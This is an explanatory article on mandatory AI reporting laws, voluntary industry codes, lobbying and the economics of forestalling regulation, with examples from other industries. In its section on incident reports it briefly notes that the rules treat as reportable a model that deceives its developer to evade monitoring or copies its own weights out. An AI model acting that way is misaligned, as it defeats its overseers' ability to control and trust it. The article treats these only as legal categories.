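# Industry self-regulation and lobbying against mandatory AI reporting rules

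## What AI reporting rules ask for, and what self-regulation is

An AI reporting rule is a legal duty to give a government or the public specified information about AI development. For example, a company may have to report that it plans to train a very large model, or that one of its models has hurt someone. The European Union, the US federal government and several US states have passed or proposed such rules since 2023. The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the small group of companies whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

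Before the laws were passed, companies published their own safety policies and signed joint commitments. They also lobbied over whether reporting should be a legal duty and what that duty should include. Self-regulation and lobbying affect each other. A company that already publishes its safety tests can tell legislators that a law requiring this is unnecessary, and a legislator can reply that such a law would require little extra work from the company.

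### What a developer may have to report

The earliest report a government can ask for is notice of a training run. During training, a model works through a large body of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) but never made final would have required companies to email the department each quarter with a list of any very large runs planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The EU's AI Act requires a company to give notice within two weeks after its model meets the legal criterion or it becomes clear that the model will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers can give notice before training ends because they have to plan these runs and set aside computing power in advance, according to the Act's preamble, quoted on the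 law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page.

A second kind of duty concerns computing clusters, which are large groups of chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one job together. The Commerce proposal would have required anyone who acquired or possessed a sufficiently powerful cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This would have covered owners who train no models themselves, such as a cloud company that rents out its machines.

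Governments can also ask for the results of safety tests. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers act like adversaries to look for flaws. The Commerce Department wanted to know, among other things, whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself, and what the company had done about the results. A duty to report results is weaker than a duty to test, because a company that has run few tests has little to report.

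Some laws instead require a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish one. The framework must cover the capability levels that trigger concern, the safeguards that apply at those levels, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights (parameters) against theft. Developers must also publish a shorter transparency report with each new model. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

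Some rules also require incident reports, which notify an authority that a model caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Definitions of a reportable incident differ. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, including one in which the model copies its own weights out. SB 53 does cover one type of incident without requiring injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

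Reporting rules vary in who receives the reports as well as in what they contain. The Commerce proposal named the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls. In the EU, the recipient is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois chose both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Researchers, journalists and rival companies can check published documents, while confidential ones can contain detail that a company would never publish. California's SB 53 uses both. Frameworks are public, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and companies privately send the emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

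### Why governments want the information early

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Reporting can ease this dilemma because it constrains developers less than a licence or ban would, and it produces some of the evidence needed to tighten or loosen policy later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up.

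The Commerce Department's reasons were more military. It wanted to know how many US companies could build these models, whether the models were reliable enough for defence equipment, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them, and what a foreign adversary might do with one. The answers are more useful before a model is in service, but an incident report usually arrives after something has gone wrong, when it can help prevent the next incident or stop the current one from spreading.

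The California Legislature explained why it thought reporting should be compulsory in the opening findings of SB 53. It accepted that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but held that a law was necessary because not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Someone who expects those developers to improve on their own could accept the same facts and oppose the law. Much of the dispute over self-regulation is about which of these views is right.

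### Measuring a training run

Most of these duties apply only to models above a certain size, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The speed of a chip or a cluster is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week, that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

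For large language models of the standard type, there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

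Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Legislators use this number to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The model in the example is well above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, 10^25 FLOP, but reaches only a little over a third of California's, 10^26 FLOP. Whether this developer has anything to report therefore depends entirely on which of the two thresholds applies.

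A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieve. The same model would take about 53 days to train on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Assembling that many chips takes planning, so a company can tell in advance that it will reach a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. For this model the range is about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, and both ends are on the same side of the threshold.

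There is less agreement on which computing to count toward the total. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further rounds of training. Heim and Koessler argued for leaving those rounds out because in 2024 they usually added around 1% to the computing used, and other companies often repeat them on the same model. The EU and California count them. The Commission also counts the computing used to generate private artificial training data, including data the developer throws away, but not the computing used for safety testing or failed experiments.

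A deeper problem is that compute is only a stand-in for risk. Heim and Koessler defend it because it tends to rise with capability, is easy to calculate, and is available before anyone can test the finished model. But they concede that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Even a 5-fold increase would make the model in the example comparable to one trained well past 10^26. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and generally should not determine which safeguards a developer needs.

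### From company policy to co-regulation

Self-regulation means that the members of an industry write, monitor and enforce rules for themselves. Its defenders say it is quicker and cheaper than legislation and draws on knowledge that officials lack. The last point has some force in AI because, as Singer and colleagues note, the frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The standard objection is that any organisation policing itself has a conflict of interest. The term covers several quite different arrangements, and both arguments depend on which one is used. The arrangements differ most in who can change the rules and who can punish a breach.

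A single company's policy is the loosest form of self-regulation. The company writes it and can change it at any time, and outsiders who object can do little but complain publicly. An industry code, or voluntary code, is a set of commitments that several companies adopt without being legally required to. One example is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which had 20 signatories according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A shared code makes companies easier to compare and is more awkward for them to abandon, but breaking it carries no fine.

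A self-regulatory organisation is a standing body, run or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and may enforce them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body in the United States, is a strong version because brokerage firms have to belong to it and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The Commission is a backstop, meaning a public authority or credible threat of law that takes over if self-regulation fails. Other self-regulatory organisations have no government supervisor, and a member that dislikes a ruling can resign.

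In co-regulation, a statute sets the duties and a code supplies the details. CSIS calls the EU's approach "coregulatory". The AI Act imposes broad obligations, and a code of practice describes measures that satisfy them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the AI Office by other means that they comply with the Act, and they may face more requests for information. California's approach is similar. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and SB 53 requires the developer to follow it and forbids materially false statements about whether it has. The state can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

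### Forestalling a law and preempting one

People use "pre-emption" in two senses in this debate. In the political sense, companies adopt a code, legislators conclude that the problem is being handled, and no law passes. "Forestalling" is a clearer word for this. In the strict legal sense, federal law displaces state law. Congress can say so explicitly in a statute, or a court can infer it from one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) discusses both routes.

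Preemption can also set either a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would survive only if the federal law were a floor. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the legal newswire Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

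Forestalling prevents a law from being passed, whereas preemption uses a federal law to override state ones. A company can pursue both by pointing to its voluntary code when a state proposes a reporting rule, then supporting a federal ceiling once the rule has passed. Companies would then have to report only what the federal law requires, which would be nothing if it set a ceiling without a reporting duty.

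### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Lobbying means trying to influence what legislators and officials decide, and is usually done by or for a company, trade association or campaign group. It includes private meetings, written comments on draft rules and proposed wording for amendments. It is legal, and some of it is useful because the people who run training clusters know things about them that legislators do not.

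Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence makes regulation serve that industry at the public's expense. It is much harder to establish than lobbying. Suppose a legislature raises a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP after developers complain, so that the 400-billion-parameter model above no longer counts. The lobbying succeeded, but to show capture, one would also have to show that the public lost by the change and that the legislature would not have made it for its own reasons. One such reason is that a low threshold can cover models that pose little risk, as Heim and Koessler warn.

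### Duties in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give notice of models above the threshold and to report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine companies over these duties since August 2026. Since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), California's SB 53 has required published frameworks, transparency reports, confidential risk summaries and incident reports. New York has enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois has enacted Senate Bill 315. The first Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). None of these four laws requires the owner of a computing cluster to report it.

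## How a voluntary code can keep a law from passing

The economic theory of forestalling laws comes from research on pollution. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many US companies cut emissions that no law limited. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explained this by treating political action like entry into a market. Just as an established company can sometimes keep a rival out by making entry unattractive, an industry can keep citizens from campaigning for a law by giving them part of what they want beforehand.

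### Why citizens may settle for less than a law

The theory starts from the fact that campaigning is expensive. People have to find out how a problem affects them and which remedies might work, then agree on what to lobby for. In the 1998 draft of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell and colleagues call the expense of doing this "organising costs". They assume these costs are zero for companies, because an industry has few members and each can work out fairly easily what a rule would cost it.

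In the model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government orders a further cut that depends on how much each side spends. The companies anticipate this and choose the smallest voluntary cut that makes a campaign not worth its cost to citizens, as long as this is cheaper for the companies than a political fight. Such a cut can exist because it saves citizens the cost of campaigning for a law.

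Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) examines whether voluntary agreements between regulators and polluters help or harm the environment. Their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), models a regulator and a polluter negotiating, knowing that a law will pass with some probability if they fail to agree. With a single company, some agreement always benefits both sides, and the more likely the law is, the larger the agreed cut in pollution generally is. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the socially best level, but it doesn't always.

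### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. It combines the organising cost from Maxwell and colleagues with the probability from Segerson and Miceli.

Suppose a law would be worth 80 to the public and would cost industry 60. The law has a 0.6 probability of passing if the public mobilises and no chance otherwise. Mobilising costs the public 24. Without a voluntary code, the public mobilises, for an expected net gain of 0.6 × 80 − 24 = 24. Industry's expected cost is 0.6 × 60 = 36.

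Industry can instead adopt a code of strength s, where 0 means no code and 1 means everything the law would require. The code gives the public 80s and costs industry 60s². The square means that the first measures are cheap and the last ones expensive. Once the code is in place, a law would add only 80(1 − s), so the public stays home if

0.6 × 80(1 − s) ≤ 24

A voluntary code of strength 0.5 is enough to keep the law from passing. Industry pays 15 instead of an expected 36, and the public gets 40 instead of 24. Both sides gain, partly because nobody pays for a campaign and partly because a half-strength code costs only a quarter as much as the law.

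The code gives the public 40, half of what the law would have given it. That is better than an uncertain and expensive campaign, but worse than a law that has already passed. To work, the code has to come before the public spends its 24 on the campaign. After that, any remaining chance of a better law is worth pursuing, so only a code as strong as the law would end the campaign, and industry would rather fight than offer one.

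### What changes the strength of the code

Now suppose lobbying cuts the law's chance of passing to 0.3. A campaign would then be worth 0.3 × 80 = 24, which equals its cost, so the public doesn't campaign and industry needs no code. Industry would spend up to 15 on this lobbying, the amount the code would have cost. Codes and lobbying are therefore substitutes. Companies can still use both, by lobbying to make the law less likely to pass and then adopting a weaker code than they would otherwise have needed.

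| Chance that the law passes if the public mobilises | Strength of code needed | Cost of the code to industry | Value of the code to the public | Value of a campaign to the public, with no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 15 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 23.4 | 50 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 29.4 | 56 | 56 |

The same industry offers the public 50 or nothing, depending on the threat of regulation behind its code. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who hold that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

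Distrust can also drive out honest codes and leave those the industry doesn't mean to keep, unless someone outside the industry can check whether companies do what they promised. If the public expects industry to keep only half of what it promises, s/2 replaces s in the condition above, and the code must promise s = 1. An industry that meant to keep this promise in full would pay 60, so it would do better to fight the law, at an expected cost of 36. An industry that meant to keep only half of it would pay 15, so it would sign.

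The code industry offers also depends on how much it costs the public to organise. If that cost falls from 24 to 12, industry needs a code of strength 0.75 to prevent a campaign. That code costs industry 33.75 and gives the public 60. If the organising cost falls below about 11, preventing a campaign would cost industry more than fighting one, so industry offers nothing. At an organising cost of 10, for example, the public has to campaign and expects only 38, slightly less than it got when organising cost 24. Maxwell and colleagues found that lower organising costs can also leave the public worse off in their general model, which made them wary of governments paying for citizens' campaigns. When organising costs are very high, citizens are "blockaded" from politics and companies need not offer anything.

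This matters especially for reporting rules because getting information is part of the cost of organising. Maxwell and colleagues argued that a public register of toxic releases would lower that cost for citizens and so increase the threat of regulation. If AI reports did the same, developers would have a reason to resist them besides the paperwork. In the example, reports that cut the organising cost from 24 to 12 would more than double what industry has to spend on a voluntary code sufficient to keep a law from passing.

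### Testing the theory

In the 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues tested whether a stronger threat of regulation leads companies to pollute less. They studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release was then unregulated, though companies had to disclose it. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. For each US state and year, the researchers divided releases by the value of goods shipped from seven industries that accounted for over 70% of the releases. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of the population that belonged to the environmental groups Sierra Club or Natural Resources Defense Council.

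Pollution may itself affect who joins such groups or where environmentalists choose to live, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education, voting and population, which explained nearly three-quarters of the variation. They then used predicted membership to explain releases, controlling for income, population, land and water area, and the general downward trend. States with higher predicted membership released less per dollar of goods shipped, and the effect was highly statistically significant. The published version's abstract reports the same conclusion.

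The draft also describes a voluntary federal programme, announced in 1991, that asked companies to halve their releases of the same 17 chemicals by 1995. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals on the register. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have taken the programme as a sign that regulation was coming.

This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that threats produce restraint. The method works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through membership of environmental groups, but better-educated states might have cleaner factories for other reasons. The test also does not show that the restraint kept any law from passing.

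In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The working paper (Malhotra and colleagues, 2017) made a stronger claim, reporting an effect only when nearly all companies joined. The experiments measured how people responded to information, so they are only indirect evidence of how a legislature would vote.

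### Free riding on a code

If a voluntary code prevents a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing, so each would like the others to bear the cost. Maxwell and colleagues found that this makes it harder, but not impossible, to prevent a law. Even when companies can't coordinate, each may still do its part if it knows that the public would otherwise mobilise. But this works only if the public's organising costs are higher than they would need to be if the companies could coordinate. They concluded that competition law should let companies coordinate on voluntary pollution cuts.

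In their model every company does too little. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that some companies may instead do all the work while others do none. They give an example of two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants a total of 16 and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the companies don't get there voluntarily. The profits are:

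| | Company B joins | Company B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A joins** | A: 96, B: 96 | A: 84, B: 100 |
| **Company A stays out** | A: 100, B: 84 | A: 64, B: 64 |

If B joins, A earns more by staying out, because B will cut emissions for both of them. If B stays out, A does better to join and make the whole cut itself than to pay the tax. So in equilibrium, exactly one company joins. The government meets its target, but wastefully, because the two companies earn 184 between them before tax, compared with 192 if they had shared the cut equally. Dawson and Segerson found the same pattern with more companies, where a subgroup joins and meets the target for everyone.

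This is fairly reassuring about pollution, because one company's extra cuts can make up for another's emissions, but it is less reassuring about AI. A careful developer can't cancel out a rival's dangerous model by being twice as careful, and its test results don't show what the rival's model does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole AI industry, and that each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the cost. The paper proposes requiring developers to join a common insurance scheme, with the insurer acting as the industry's self-regulator.

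### When forestalling harms the public

Thomas Lyon, who co-developed the original model, argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), in the magazine *Regulation*, that the public was "unlikely to be harmed". If a code turns out to be too weak, he reasoned, citizens can still campaign for a law, using the resources they saved by not campaigning earlier. They may even get a stricter law by building on what companies have already done.

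The argument holds only if the code leaves citizens at least as well off as before. In the model, a voluntary cut makes citizens less eager for a law and companies more determined to resist one, because further cuts would be more expensive. Maxwell and colleagues focus on the case where these reactions are modest, so that each unit of voluntary cuts displaces less than one unit of mandatory cuts. But a code might also persuade legislators that the problem is under control. Suppose that in the worked example a code of strength 0.1 lowered the law's chance of passing from 0.6 to one third. The public would not campaign, since a campaign would gain it only 24, and it would end up with 8 instead of the 24 it expected without a code.

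Companies also have to keep the code. Maxwell and colleagues assume that they can't go back on it, for example because they have installed cleaner equipment in their factories. A company can rewrite an AI safety policy much more easily than it can replace such equipment. If the public trusts a code of strength 0.5 and industry keeps only half of it, the public gets 20, which is less than the campaign was worth. In this example, the code harms the public whenever industry keeps less than 60% of it.

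*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies agreements that aren't legally binding. The government's only punishment for a broken agreement is to start the process of passing a law, so a company compares the cost of complying now with the cost of a law later. In the paper's worked example, complying costs 15 and breaking the agreement leads to an expected future cost of 36. Industry therefore complies only if it cares about a future cost at least 42% as much as the same cost today. A company that cares less about the future may sign just to delay the law, with no intention of complying.

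Glachant also assumed that companies lobby the legislature, which weakens any law it passes. Under this assumption, a voluntary agreement does better than a law in two situations. In one, lobbying has little influence and the company is patient, so it complies because it fears a strict law later. In the other, lobbying has a lot of influence and the company is impatient. The agreement is poor, but the law would be worse. When legislators resist lobbying and the company is impatient, a law is better. The model is about pollution, but this last case seems relevant to an AI developer that thinks the next year or two will decide who leads the industry.

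Delay can be a drawback of self-regulation even when companies behave well. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which adds activists and boycotts to the theory, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Governments can also weaken their own threat to legislate. Lyon points out that an industry has more reason to spend money on defeating a proposed law if it expects the government to offer a friendly voluntary programme, perhaps with subsidies, when the law fails.

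Voluntary action can also make a law more likely, especially when a single company acts alone. Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making them by 1999, which suggested to regulators that substitutes were affordable. By June 1990 governments had agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. DuPont was well ahead of its competitors in making substitutes and gained the most from the stricter rule. An AI developer that already publishes its safety tests might similarly gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

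### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

The pollution models leave out the fear that a careful company will lose to a faster one, which matters a great deal in AI. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers for a large prize. A developer can take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and move v times as fast. If it skips them throughout, a disaster destroys everything it has gained with probability r.

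Two reckless developers do better than two careful ones if v(1 − r) is greater than 1, because the gain in speed then outweighs the risk of losing the prize. In the main simulations v is 1.5, so recklessness is better for both when the risk is below about 33%. When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v), or about 78%, developers learn to be careful without any rules. Between these two levels they face a dilemma, because both would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted to race.

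One solution is to punish developers that skip precautions. In the model, effective punishment reduces racing in the dilemma zone, but it also reduces racing at low risk, where Han and colleagues regard racing as beneficial innovation. They therefore let developers promise to be safe before the race starts. The promise counts only if both developers make it. A developer that breaks it is slowed down, either by an outside institution or by its rival, which usually loses some speed too by punishing it. A developer that never promised faces no penalty.

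Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. At low risk, most refused to promise and raced. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers promised to be safe, punished partners who cheated, and raced against anyone who refused to promise, so refusing gave no head start over them. At higher risk, most developers were careful without promising anything. There was less unsafe development in the dilemma zone than with weak punishment alone, and more innovation at low risk than with strong punishment for everyone. But when punishing a cheater slowed both developers equally, some cheaters survived.

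The model supports enforceable commitments more than voluntary codes in general. In it, developers can see who has promised and who has cheated, and a penalty falls on those who cheat. Most voluntary AI codes have no such penalty. California's SB 53 has one, but it is a law that large developers can't opt out of. Someone also has to detect the cheating. A mandatory reporting rule could help with that, and so might make a voluntary commitment work better.

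In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so when they call racing collectively better, they are counting only developers. If a disaster also hurt the public, racing would be justified at fewer levels of risk, and perhaps at none. The model also has no legislature, so it can't show whether commitments would keep a law from passing.

An experiment with real people suggests that the pressure to race is strong. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

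The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. A voluntary code would have to overcome both tendencies. Participants couldn't make binding promises to each other, so nobody yet knows whether the commitments that worked in the simulations would have changed how they played.

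## What industry codes did in other fields

The theory of forestalling predicts that a voluntary code will be roughly as strong as the threat of a law behind it, and that companies will follow it only if someone can catch them breaking it. Companies in the video game, online advertising, chemical, car and nuclear power industries adopted codes when new legal restrictions looked possible. Officials and researchers later checked the results, much more thoroughly in some industries than in others.

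### Video games

In December 1993 US senators held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission that could impose age ratings if the industry didn't produce an adequate system within a year. Games companies founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and the bill went no further. The board gives each game an age rating, such as M for players aged 17 and over. Console makers and most large shops refuse unrated games, so publishers have a strong reason to take part.

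A rating does little if shops ignore it, and for several years nobody checked systematically whether they did. On 1 June 1999, weeks after the Columbine school shooting, President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy M-rated games. The FTC reported that 85% of them succeeded in 2000, six years after the board was founded. The Entertainment Merchants Association, which represents retailers, later recalled that people in the industry were "unpleasantly surprised".

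The share then fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in 2005. It was 20% in the survey published in FTC (2008) and 13% in the FTC's 2013 results. National chains improved faster than regional and local shops. In 2005, the chains sold to 35% of the teenagers, while the regional and local shops sold to 63%.

The surveys alone don't explain this, because the FTC also tested cinemas and music shops, which had their own rating or labelling schemes. In 2003, teenagers managed to buy music recordings with a warning label in 83% of attempts and tickets for R-rated films in 36%, the FTC reported. In the round before 2013, about two-thirds could still buy the music and a third could get into the films, but only 13% could buy the games, according to GamesRadar's *Videogame retailers finish first in FTC's undercover study*. One plausible reason is that games shops faced a more serious threat. In 2006,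 many state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban sales of violent games to minors, arguing that shops didn't enforce the ratings, according to *Survey*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times.

Several states passed bans, but courts blocked them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, mainly because it restricted free speech. The majority added that the voluntary ratings left only a modest gap for a law to fill, and cited the FTC's evidence that the games industry did better than film and music. The code, which the industry had adopted 17 years earlier, therefore helped to defeat a law, though the free-speech objection might have been enough on its own.

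### Online advertising

In the late 1990s advertising networks began tracking people across websites to decide which adverts to show them. According to the World Privacy Forum (2011), a privacy group, some networks formed the Network Advertising Initiative in 1999, when the FTC showed an interest in the practice. In 2000 the FTC urged Congress to pass a consumer privacy law. That July it endorsed the initiative's principles, under which members would tell people about the tracking and let them opt out, but it still wanted a law to cover companies that didn't join. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing law.

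Congress passed no general online privacy law in the following decade. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, says the industry's claims for self-regulation were the main reason. This is hard to prove, because a new administration took office in 2001 and Congress had other priorities after the attacks of 11 September.

In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) concluded that the initiative's code had failed both to protect consumers and to regulate the industry. People opted out by accepting a cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer, but the opt-out cookie did not work consistently. Anyone who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out. By 2002 the initiative had only two full members, and it still had two in 2003. The World Privacy Forum pointed out that the initiative's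 associate members didn't have to follow the principles.

Some of the networks had gone out of business or merged in the dot-com crash, so the fall in membership doesn't prove that companies left because the threat had passed. But monitoring also weakened. In March 2002, TRUSTe, a private company that handled complaints for the initiative, reported receiving 30 complaints about the opt-out cookie. By December 2004 it was reporting issues resolved instead of complaints received. From 2005 it gave only a total, and after August 2006 it published nothing specific to the initiative.

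The FTC took up the subject again in late 2007 and proposed principles for this kind of advertising. The Network Advertising Initiative revised its code in 2008, and by 2015 it had about 100 members, according to its *2015 Annual Compliance Report*. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes both a self-regulatory framework that members must join and the group's lobbying of legislators and regulators on privacy law.

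### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

The industry worried more about regulation in general than about any single bill. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists avoiding government intervention among the association's reasons for the programme. Nick Basta, who defended the programme in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, conceded that it may have begun as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation". The programme didn't stop Congress from greatly strengthening the Clean Air Act in 1990,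 and nobody has shown whether it kept other rules from passing.

According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members took on ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say how much, so a company could in principle satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

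King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that US factories must report to by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

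Large, well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than similar ones. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made things worse, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

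Total toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A trade association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement under its code, even though its members did no better than nonmembers. King and Lenox also considered an innocent explanation for their result, that members reported their releases more carefully than others in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

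The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. If those that joined were already struggling to cut pollution, the programme would look useless even if it helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods relied on companies joining as a whole rather than plant by plant. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes anyway, joining is a likely cause.

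They found that plants whose owners took part released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners didn't. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no difference in pollution relative to plant size, and found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't reduce what its owner spends on cleaning up another. Neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

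The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that taking part prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the effect fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which they estimated still saved $180 million a year. A code without penalties may have helped with accidents but not with pollution because accidents are expensive for the company that has them, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

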